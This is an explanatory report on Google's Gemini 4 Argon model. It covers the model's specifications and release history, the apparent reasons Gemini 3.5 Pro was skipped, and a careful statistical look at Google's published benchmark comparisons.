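# Gemini 4 Argon: Google's 2026 flagship model and the evidence on its abilities, cost and safety

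## What Google released

Gemini 4 Argon is a Google large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text and other data to write text in response to requests. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying users and developers on 13 October. It was the first model in the Gemini 4 family and, for a few weeks, the company's flagship. Google uses the name Gemini for both its main line of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them.

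*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which announced the model, named three uses for it: coding, knowledge work in companies, and cyber defense. Knowledge work means professional desk work with documents and figures. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) gave law and finance as examples. Cyber defense means finding and repairing flaws in software before attackers can exploit them. Google's developer changelog also described Argon as built for agentic, mathematical and scientific tasks as well as coding, and *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) listed creative writing among the things Google had trained it to do well. These are Google's descriptions of its own product, and they are useful mainly for deciding what a fair test of the model would have to cover.

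### Tokens, context and reasoning effort

Language models handle text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break up into several tokens. 100 tokens come to about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Google states its length limits and prices in tokens.

The context window is the total amount of material a model can work with at one time. Argon's holds 1,048,576 tokens (about one million), according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That is roughly 630,000 to 840,000 English words, enough for several long novels or a fair-sized codebase. Beyond the window, the model has only what it learned in training and whatever a tool fetches for it. Its training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and it has no information about later events except what appears in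 its context. The release notes don't give a cutoff for Argon, so developers can't tell from them how out of date its training data is.

Gemini 3 Pro, the flagship that opened the previous generation in November 2025, accepted text, code, images, audio, video and PDF files and returned only text, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Argon is the same kind of model, and Google has other models for generating images, speech and music. A newer feature is what Google calls agentic video understanding. The model requests a transcript, some frames or a stretch of audio, depending on the question, instead of turning the whole recording into tokens. When Google introduced the technique in September for its smaller Flash models, it said this used up to 88% fewer tokens on long recordings.

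Argon can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Google calls the setting that controls how much it reasons the "thinking level"; the more general name is "reasoning effort". Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian version of its page on thinking, lists three levels for Argon. Low suits large volumes of simple requests where speed matters. Medium, the default, gives up some depth to answer faster. High is for problems that need many steps or repeated tool use. Some older Gemini models also had a "minimal" level that nearly turned reasoning off, but Google dropped it for Gemini 4.

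Google bills reasoning tokens as output. In an example on the same page, an earlier Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 in an exchange of 1,525 tokens, 886 of them for reasoning. Hard problems take far more. The same model at low and high reasoning levels can give different answers at quite different prices, so a score or cost for Argon means little unless the tester also states the level.

### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

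Google aims Argon at long jobs, which a model does as an agent, working through many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. The model only writes text. To check whether a program works, it writes a command, and separate software called the harness runs the command and puts the result into the context window. The model then writes its next step. The harness also supplies the instructions and tools, and determines what happens when a step fails.

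CodeMender is a Google tool that finds and repairs security flaws in program code. Users have been able to run it with Argon since 13 October, although a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, remained the default. According to Google Cloud's notes, CodeMender stops any command after at most five minutes, shows the model no more than 256 kibibytes of a file in one step, and tries again after hitting a usage limit. It counts a flaw as fixed only once the repaired program builds and passes its tests. These rules are part of the harness rather than of Argon, but each could change how well Argon appears to do.

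A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that testers can compare models on equal terms. When each task is a question with a short answer, the score depends mostly on the model and its reasoning effort. The score also depends on the harness if the tasks call for an agent, so two testers can honestly publish different scores for the same model. The choice of tasks also limits what a score shows. For example, a benchmark of small repairs to well-known programs is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a month-long rebuild of a company's private code.

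### The one-million-token output limit

Argon's most unusual specification is its output limit, the most tokens a model can produce in one response. The limit is 1,048,576 tokens, the same as its context window. Gemini 3 Pro could already read that much, but it could write only 65,536 tokens at a time (given as 64,000 in most comparisons), a sixteenth of Argon's limit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading competitor, has a reported limit of 128,000. In English prose, Gemini 3 Pro's limit is roughly 40,000 to 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and Argon's is well over 600,000.

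Argon's context window and output limit are easy to confuse because they are the same size. The context window covers all the tokens in a request, including what the user sent, while the output limit covers only what the model adds. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that input, thinking and output share the same million tokens. If a developer sends Argon 600,000 tokens of code, at most 448,576 remain for the reasoning and the answer together. Output can approach a million tokens only if the request is short, and at high reasoning effort a good part of that output may be reasoning.

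Argon reaches its longest outputs on Google Cloud through "continuation tokens", which let a program resume an unfinished response where it stopped and are unrelated to tokens of text. At launch, they worked only in the beta version of Google Cloud's programming interface, which Google Cloud listed as a known issue.

An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google представила Gemini 4 Argon с миллионом выходных токенов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), presented Argon as a model for jobs that run for many hours. Longer responses could plausibly help with such jobs, because an agent's output includes every command, every draft of code and all the reasoning in between, as well as its final report. A response that reaches the limit breaks off unfinished. Translating a large program into another programming language, or drafting a long set of interlocking contracts, could easily pass 64,000 tokens.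 With a lower limit, the harness has to split such a job into pieces and join the results, which may not fit together.

Most agents, though, work in many short responses, with a tool's result after each, and the output limit applies to each response separately. Better harnesses further reduce the need for long responses. In September 2026 Google changed its Antigravity agent, a coding agent that developers can run on Google's servers, so that it edits a file by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. To change ten lines in a file of 5,000, an agent now needs perhaps a few hundred tokens of output, where a rewrite would take tens of thousands. The context window limits such agents more than the output limit does, because it fills up with the history of the job, and Argon's window is no larger than Gemini 3 Pro's.

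So the higher limit probably matters a good deal for long unbroken pieces of reasoning or writing, but less for ordinary agent work than you might expect from a sixteenfold increase. Only tests near the limit can show whether Argon's work stays coherent at that length.

### The Gemini 4 family and Argon's retirement

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a model card for each release, a short document on how it designed and evaluated the model. Its *Model cards* index dates Argon's card 13 October 2026. According to its card, Argon is not a modification of a prior model, unlike the three models that followed in November. Carbon was reportedly derived from Argon, and Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon. The table's release dates and descriptions for these three models come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog.

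| Model | General release, 2026 | Reported basis | How Google describes it | Thinking levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | Not a modification of a prior model | For complex coding, agentic, math and science tasks | Low, medium (default), high |
| Carbon | 10 November | Argon | Its most capable reasoning model | Low, medium (default), high |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Carbon | Fast and efficient, for everyday coding and agents | Low, medium, high (default), xhigh |
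| Neon | 18 November | Carbon | Frontier-level, with fast completion of whole tasks | Low, medium, high (default), xhigh |

Google also made a second version of Argon, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, for defensive security work. It is open only to members of the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted cyber defenders early access to Google's models. Its default thinking level is high. Results for one version may not apply to the other.

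A model "based on" another may have had anything from a little extra training to a substantial rebuild, so that description alone does not establish how far findings about Argon apply to Carbon. The two models share a programming interface, usage limits and prices per token. But Google warns developers that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes it slower and more expensive.

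Google has not disclosed Argon's size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Without that number, outsiders cannot work out how much of any improvement over Gemini 3 came from a bigger model and how much from better training or longer reasoning.

Argon was Google's flagship only briefly. Google announced Carbon on 28 October, at first only for selected cyber defenders, and Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, called Argon the previous flagship fifteen days after most customers could first use it. On 1 December, the day Argon's price doubled, Google declared the model deprecated, which means it still works but is being phased out. As of 5 December 2026, Google still offers Argon, but from 15 December developers will no longer be able to select it in AI Studio, Google's website for trying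 out models. Programs that request Argon through the Gemini API, which outside software uses to call Google's models, will get Carbon at Carbon's rates. A feature that Google added to the API on 3 December works only with the other three Gemini 4 models.

The notice applies to developers who use the API. It sets no date for the Gemini app, where subscribers to two of Google's paid plans got Argon in October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Google Cloud's separate platform for businesses has its own retirement schedule. Testers usually use the API, though, and anyone who sends a benchmark to "gemini-4-argon" there after 15 December will be testing Carbon.

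Most of the evidence on Argon therefore comes from the nine weeks between its general release and that date, or from the early-access period before it. Google produced the largest share: its benchmark results, the price list, and case reports from its engineers and scientists. Google DeepMind ran most of the safety tests, and outside evaluators did some checks. Independent testing firms ranked Argon against its rivals and measured what it cost to run. Accounts of how it works inside developer tools and Search come mainly from the companies that offer those products.

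## Why the flagship came late

Google released its flagship Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and the next flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three months later on 19 February 2026, according to AI Scroll's *Google's Next Gemini Looks Imminent* (2026). Argon followed more than seven months after that. Google had promised another flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026 but never released it.

Google did quickly release smaller models under the name Flash, which it uses for models that are faster and cheaper than its flagship Pro line. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted the releases from 3.5 Flash in May to 3.8 Flash in September.

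| Date | Model | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Flagship |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flagship |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Smaller |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Smaller |
| Mid-August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Smaller |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Smaller |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (announced) | Flagship |

The Flash models improved considerably over the summer, especially at programming. The DeepSWE benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program. On version 1.1, 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort passed about 74% of runs, level with Claude Opus 5, a much more expensive model from Anthropic. But Shao reported that 3.8 Flash, Google's best model in early September, ranked only tenth on the general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

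### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google has said little about 3.5 Pro. On 19 May, at I/O, its annual developer conference, the company wrote that it was already using the model internally and looked forward to "rolling it out next month", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you", and gave no reason for the wait.

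June passed without a release or a new date. On 16 July a spokesperson told Reuters that Google was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners, as Babu reported. Five days later, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* promised the model "soon". It also said that Google had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. On 22 July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that 3.5 Pro was still in testing and Gemini 4 was under way. In early September Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon".

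Then Google announced Argon. Google DeepMind's list of announcements goes straight from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon. Google appears never to have announced that it had cancelled 3.5 Pro.

In the press report *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the model had missed three deadlines but identified only two, June and a date in mid-July. Google had publicly set only the June deadline. According to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), 3.5 Pro appeared in July on Arena, a site where the public compares models. A user who posted screenshots had time for one drawing test before the model disappeared, about half an hour after it went up.

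The same article, from 11 August, relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. A day earlier, Nolan had quoted a Google spokesperson as saying 3.5 Pro was still in testing. By 1 October, 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (2026) was stating as fact that Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro, without citing the company. "Skipped" is the safer word because it doesn't assume when Google decided, or whether it ever made a formal decision.

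### The departures and the August reorganization

While 3.5 Pro was delayed, Google lost several of its best-known researchers. In mid-June Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, announced that he was moving to OpenAI. Within days John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that neither had said publicly why he was leaving. Two more AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic, according to Nolan.

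The bigger change came on 5 August, when Demis Hassabis, who had cofounded DeepMind and run it since, stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations, reporting to Pichai. On the same day Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat.

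Dean and Vinyals mattered most to Gemini. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported that both described themselves online as Gemini's co-leads, and that Pichai's memo to staff mentioned Dean and Ghemawat but not the other two. The split was not hostile, at least financially, since Alphabet invested in the new company and Google agreed to supply its computing power for the first year.

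According to Cai, who covered the memos for Reuters, Hassabis said he was changing roles because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, was close. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on AGI. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the moves by Hassabis and Dean were unconnected, and that Google did not attribute the reorganization to late models. But Pichai wrote in his memo that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

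### Was it the coding?

Google missed its June target for 3.5 Pro and then never released the model. A good explanation of the missed date may be a poor explanation of why the model never came out.

Weak coding is the best-supported explanation for the missed deadline. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that Google was taking extra time to improve 3.5 Pro, particularly at coding. Its reporters had spoken to ten current and former employees, none of whom would be named. Search Engine Journal's account makes clear that the ten were describing frustration inside the company, not necessarily confirming the reason for the delay. The most specific technical claim came from one of them, who said Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results.

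Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, inferred from those dates that development had gone through a "reset" between the conference and the missed launch. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a company still changing its training data in late June was probably not about to release the finished model. Bloomberg also called the model months behind schedule, although the public deadline had passed only about two weeks before. Its sources were presumably referring to an earlier internal plan.

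In May Pichai said Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, partly because it had no popular coding product of the kind that supplies rivals with data. In July he told investors that coding was an area where "we need to improve", according to the transcript published by AllMind. But he did not say that weakness in coding was why 3.5 Pro was late. That explanation comes from anonymous employees.

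Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritize coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chatbots. An employee who had worked on model training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Some of these people may also have talked to Bloomberg, so the articles may not be independent confirmations. A columnist who attended I/O in person had offered the same explanation in May, in *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026), but presented it as a theory.

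According to Shao's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. People cited by the Journal also said that Flash models take less computing capacity to modify than Pro models, so several teams can try out changes in parallel. If that is right, Flash was improving faster than the Pro model that was supposed to beat it. Each new Flash release would have raised the performance 3.5 Pro needed to reach, since there is little point in selling a larger model that is barely better than a small one.

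Bloomberg's sources also blamed the company's structure. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* summarized their complaint as too many layers of stakeholders and too many overlapping coding projects, spread across DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer teams. Former employees said some colleagues believed that people should write all important code by hand. These accounts suggest a reason why Google might have been slow to fix a coding problem it knew about. By April, according to press reports, Google was addressing the problem with a special coding team that involved Kavukcuoglu and Google's cofounder Sergey Brin.

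### Lost staff and the reorganization

The departures fit the timing of the delay less well. A month before Shazeer and Jumper announced that they were leaving, Google told the I/O audience that 3.5 Pro wasn't ready. Jumper's departure is especially unlikely to have caused a coding delay. Kahn described Jumper's work since the Nobel Prize as modeling how proteins behave, along with an interest in language models as tools for science. Losing Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, could have hurt more, but nobody has said publicly what work stopped as a result.

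The delay may also have led people to leave. Employees told Nolan that people left because of frustration at being behind, aggressive recruiting, and the chance of getting rich on shares in rivals about to go public. A delayed flagship would have strengthened all of these reasons.

Half a dozen current and former employees gave Axios a broader version of the argument, saying that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed burnout from chasing competitors, and others blamed an April agreement that let the US military use Google's models. The one former employee Axios named, Alex Turner, had resigned over the military contracts and criticized Hassabis for not having a consistent presence inside the company. But Turner worked on AI safety and is not quoted on why 3.5 Pro was late. Google disputed the whole account, saying that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year before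 and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Those figures are a fair answer to talk of an exodus, but they barely reflect the loss of a few senior people, because an attrition rate counts a Gemini co-lead and a new graduate as one departure each.

The reorganization came too late to have caused Google to miss the June deadline or the reported July one. 虎嗅网 cited a Reuters report that linked the delay to internal changes at DeepMind and to departures, including Dean's, but Dean left five weeks after the end of June. The founders of Discovery Loop told Wired that the idea for the company was only weeks old. The August changes could at most have affected what Google did with 3.5 Pro afterwards.

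The change at the top of DeepMind may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. According to Reuters, he had also reported directly to Pichai as a senior vice president since June 2025, while still answering to Hassabis as the laboratory's technology chief. One engineer told Nolan that when something is going badly, Google usually responds with a large reorganization and a reallocation of computing power. On that view, the model's delay helped cause the reorganization, though Google has not endorsed this explanation.

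### A larger base model

The last explanation is that Google decided to focus on a bigger base model. A base model is the product of pre-training, before the developer trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Further training can improve a base model a great deal, but a developer who thinks the base is too small has to pre-train a new one.

Pichai came close to saying this on the July earnings call. He told an analyst that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models", that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at that level, and that the company was applying much of its computing power to the project. This is the only explanation from a named person with authority over the decision. Google was also short of computing capacity, so every chip it used on 3.5 Pro was unavailable for Gemini 4 or for customers.

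However, the analyst had asked whether Gemini could stay at the frontier, not why 3.5 Pro was late, and Pichai never said Google was giving up one model for the other. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) concluded that 3.5 Pro apparently had no place in the near-monthly releases Pichai was promising, an inference that looks good in hindsight. The larger model also does not easily explain the missed June date, since Google was still telling customers in late July to expect 3.5 Pro soon.

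This explanation makes more sense as the reason Google never came back to 3.5 Pro. By September, Google had a Flash model that could match much more expensive rivals at some coding tasks, and Gemini 4 was nearly ready. A delayed 3.5 Pro would have been the flagship for a few weeks at best. The explanation is also consistent with Argon not being a modification of an earlier model. But outsiders can't confirm that Argon's base is larger without knowing the sizes of the two models, and Google's statements don't settle whether it chose Gemini 4 over 3.5 Pro or fell back on it after 3.5 Pro disappointed.

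## What Google's own benchmarks show

When Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, it published a table comparing the model with its main rivals, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It published a slightly longer version on 13 October. Argon had the best score on most of the tests and did especially well at office work and very long documents. In coding, where Google most needed to catch up, Argon won two tests narrowly and lost two by around ten points.

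| Test | Kind of work | Argon | Best rival | Argon's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 77.9% | Opus 5.5, 74.2% | +3.7 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Coding | 91.9% | Opus 5.5, 90.3% | +1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.4% | Opus 5.5, 66.4% | −9.0 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 55.0% | Astra, 65.5% | −10.5 |
| AutomationBench | Office | 51.3% | Opus 5.5, 42.5% | +8.8 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Office | 19.6% | Fable 5.1, 6.7% | +12.9 |
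| Vals Finance Agent v2 | Office | 65.4% | Fable 5.1, about 58.9% | +6.5 |
| Vals Index | Mostly office | 68.9% | Opus 5.5, 67.0% | +1.9 |
| GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens | Long documents | 84.2% | Astra, 71.8% | +12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Science | 57.6% | Astra, 68.1% | −10.5 |

These are Google's figures as the press reported them, mainly in 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), 华尔街见闻's *谷歌推出新旗舰模型Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026).

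### How many tests did Argon win?

Published counts of Argon's leads differ, mostly because of one tie. 字母榜 counted 18 tests in the September table, of which Argon led 12 outright, Astra three and Opus 5.5 two. Argon and Astra tied at 68% on the other, CWE-bench, which tests the repair of security flaws. VentureBeat also counted 12 outright leads for Argon, while 华尔街见闻 counted 13 by including the tie.

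The October table had 19 tests. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from the AI-run outlet The Stochastic Parrot, counted 13 outright leads, one tie and five losses. Actu Alt Plus counted 14 wins out of 19, including the tie. Mashable reported 14 top scores among 18 results but also five losses, which makes 19, so it probably missed a row in its total. Argon had five losses in both months, so the simplest explanation for the change is that Google added one test and Argon came first on it.

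A count of wins gives a lead of 1.6 points the same weight as one of 12.9. Actu Alt Plus averaged the four coding tests and got 73.3% for Opus 5.5, 71.9% for Astra and 70.6% for Argon. Argon comes third on this measure, although it won half the tests, because it lost by much wider margins than it won by. An average of four unlike tests also has limited meaning, but it usefully qualifies the count of 14 wins out of 19.

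### The coding tests

Google's headline coding result was on DeepSWE, which tests whether an agent can turn short requests into working changes to existing programs. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS already let programmers take a slice of a list by giving its start and end. The task was to add a third number, the step, so that value[0:10:2] would return every second item of the first ten. The agent had to find the code that handles slices, extend it, and make it work for text as well as lists.

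Tests written by people check how the program behaves after a model changes it, so any solution that works can pass. The score is the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt. *DeepSWE*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, says the tasks were written from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks draw on 91 code repositories in five programming languages. The requests are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, an older coding test, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

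Argon's 77.9% was a record when Google published it, but it was only 4.2 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* lists that score as 73.7%.

Vibe Code Bench measures whether a model can build a working application from a plain-language description. Argon led by 1.6 points, though scores above 90% leave little room for a large lead.

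Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes from the Laude Institute, Stanford and open-source contributors, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. It tests an AI agent working in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The agent must follow written instructions to set up the machine as required, for example by installing a program and getting it to run correctly, and is graded by automatic checks. Argon scored 57.4%, nine points behind Opus 5.5 and slightly behind Astra's 58.2%.

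Argon's worst coding result relative to its rivals was on FrontierSWE v2, which consists of longer software projects, the kind of work Google recommends Argon for. Argon scored 55.0% and Astra scored 65.5%. A later table from Google DeepMind also gives 62.3% for Opus 5.5 and 56.3% for Fable 5.1, which puts Argon last of the four.

Argon's weakness seems to be in terminal work and long programming projects. 字母榜 concluded more broadly that Argon was still behind on jobs that take sustained hands-on work, and Argon's loss on Terminal-Bench Science, which sets scientific problems in a terminal, fits that reading. But Argon won the office tests, which also involve many steps with tools. When Carbon came out four weeks later and did much better, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) said that Google had historically underperformed with coding agents.

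### The office-work tests

Argon came first on all four tests that Google listed as office work. Its average was 51.3%, against 43.0% for Opus 5.5.

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. It tests whether an agent can complete a business process that spans several applications. A task might be to pick out the serious inquiries from a sales inbox, add them to the customer database, and notify the right salesperson for each. Scoring depends on whether the right information ended up in the right places, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible plan that it failed to finish. Argon scored 51.3%, compared with 42.5% for Opus 5.5, 41.4% for Astra and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. This is among the most impressive results in the table, though Argon still failed nearly half the tasks.

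Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built the Legal Agent Benchmark. It tests models on pieces of legal work, such as reviewing a set of documents and drafting advice on them. A model passes a task only if its work meets every requirement on a checklist. Argon passed 19.6% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 passed 6.7% and Astra passed 5.4%. Argon's pass rate was nearly three times that of the next model, but it still failed about four tasks out of five, which matters more to a law firm deciding whether it can leave such work to an agent.

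All-or-nothing marking can also exaggerate differences between models. Suppose each task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 92% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass about 19% of tasks (0.92²⁰), while a model that meets each requirement 87% of the time would pass about 6%. So a gap like Argon's could come from a fairly small difference in the quality of the work.

The other two tests come from the evaluation firm Vals AI. The Vals Index combines work in finance, coding, law and tax, according to IT之家's *谷歌最前沿AI模型* (2026). Argon led Opus 5.5 by 1.9 points and Astra by 5.8 on this index. On Finance Agent v2, which tests financial research, Argon led Fable 5.1 by about 6.5 points. According to Vellum, Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 61.4% on that test, higher than any rival in Argon's table, so Google's lead in financial research predates Argon.

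Outside coding and office work, Argon's clearest win was on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of connections between points and works out which points can be reached from a given start. Argon scored 99.7% on lists of up to 128,000 tokens. On the longest lists it scored 84.2%, compared with 71.8% for Astra and 66.8% for Opus 5.5. This is good evidence that Argon can trace links across most of its large context window. It is weaker evidence that Argon can understand a long contract, and the test doesn't measure how well it writes long answers, because only the input is long.

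### What a lead of 3.7 points is worth

DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks. Argon's record score of 77.9% equals 88 tasks, about four more than Opus 5.5's 74.2%. Both models would have scored somewhat differently on another, equally good set of 113 tasks.

The standard error measures roughly how far a score typically falls from what the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n):

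- Argon: √(0.779 × 0.221 / 113) = 0.039, or 3.9 points
- Opus 5.5: √(0.742 × 0.258 / 113) = 0.041, or 4.1 points
- The difference between them: √(0.039² + 0.041²) = 0.057, or 5.7 points

The lead is about two-thirds of a standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 7 points in Opus 5.5's favor to 15 points in Argon's. If the two models were equally good, Argon would finish at least this far ahead about one time in four.

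This calculation slightly understates the evidence for Argon's lead because it treats the two scores as independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. A better comparison uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. In the best case for Argon, it solved everything Opus 5.5 solved and four more tasks. If either model were equally likely to win each of those four, one model would win all four an eighth of the time, and researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than a twentieth of the time. The best case is also unlikely. If Argon won 12 of the tasks on which the models differed and lost eight, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

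A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so running each task several times reduces some of the noise in its score. It doesn't reduce the noise that comes from which tasks the benchmark includes. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Astra don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 113, so they are probably averages over several attempts. Argon's score could be from a single run or an average. In June, the benchmark's own leaderboard (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026) gave margins of error of ±4 points for Claude Fable 5 and ±6 for GPT-5.5, both larger than Argon's lead.

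Adding tasks to a benchmark makes its scores more precise, but only slowly. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a test with 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and reported that the top model's one-point lead was not statistically significant.

DeepSWE shows that Argon was among the best coding models of early October, but not that it was better than Opus 5.5 or Astra. Argon's leads on Vibe Code Bench and the Vals Index are even smaller. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance, but how much less depends on the number of tasks. By the simple method above, AutomationBench would need about 245 tasks for Argon's 8.8-point lead to be statistically significant at the usual level. FrontierSWE would need about 165 for Argon's 10.5-point loss to be significant, if its score is a plain pass rate, and benchmarks made up of long projects tend to be small.

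### Who ran the tests, and how

The table is subject to sampling error, and its numbers also came from several sources rather than one neutral tester. The Stochastic Parrot found that Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of the 19 tests in October. For DeepSWE, according to 华尔街见闻, Google ran Argon with an agent harness called mini-swe-agent and took the rival models' scores from public leaderboards and their developers' own reports.

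That mismatch may not matter much, because DeepSWE also normally uses the mini-swe-agent harness. But the general practice can produce score differences that have nothing to do with the models. Google's method documents for earlier models describe its usual approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation*, from February, says the company scored its own model on single attempts, averaged several trials on smaller tests, and took most rivals' scores from their developers, using results at the rivals' maximum reasoning settings where it could find them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) identifies which scores Google computed and which came from outside leaderboards.

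Using the maximum settings is fair to rivals, but models may do quite different amounts of work at those settings. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests with Argon at its top setting, "high", and Astra at its top setting, "max". Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000.

The harness can matter even more. Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 4 Neon on a coding test called SWE-sweep with two harnesses. When each model ran in its own company's harness, Neon scored 39.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 8.3%. When every model ran in the same simple harness, Neon scored 12.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 11.6%, so Neon's lead shrank from more than 30 points to about one. Google deserves some credit for publishing both results. The second is a better comparison of the models, though a customer who plans to use Google's harness may reasonably care about the first.

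Argon's deficit to Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also shrank, from nine points to 2.5, when a later Google table replaced the original scores with results that Artificial Analysis had measured for all the models. Argon's score barely changed, from 57.4% to 57.1%, but Opus 5.5 fell from 66.4% to 59.6%. The original figure for Opus 5.5 probably came from a more favorable harness or setting, which made Google's own model look worse by comparison. On Terminal-Bench Science, Argon trailed Astra by about ten points in both versions of the table.

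On RiemannBench, a mathematics test, Google's table for Carbon lists Argon at 76.0% and Opus 5.5 at 69.6%. Its table for Neon lists Opus 5.5 at 80.0% on a test of the same name. If the higher figure is right for comparable conditions, Argon does not beat Opus 5.5 on this test. Even Carbon scored below Argon, at 72.0%. A gap of a few points on this test is evidently weak evidence that one model is better than another.

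### Which tests and which rivals

Google also left GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 out of the table. 华尔街见闻 noted that GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Argon at its introductory rate, which made it an obvious alternative for buyers. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Argon would still have ranked first on the Vals Index if Google had included Sonnet 5.5, since that model was second with 67.04%, almost level with Opus 5.5.

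Android Bench is Google's public test of how well models build Android apps. Google added Argon to it on 26 October. HelenTech's *最新 Android Bench、Gemini 4 Argon は 6 位* (2026) reports that Argon came sixth, with about half the pass rate of first-placed Sonnet 5.5. Given that result, Google is very unlikely to have rigged the test in its own favor. The test covers only Android app development, but the result shows how much a coding ranking can depend on the kind of code.

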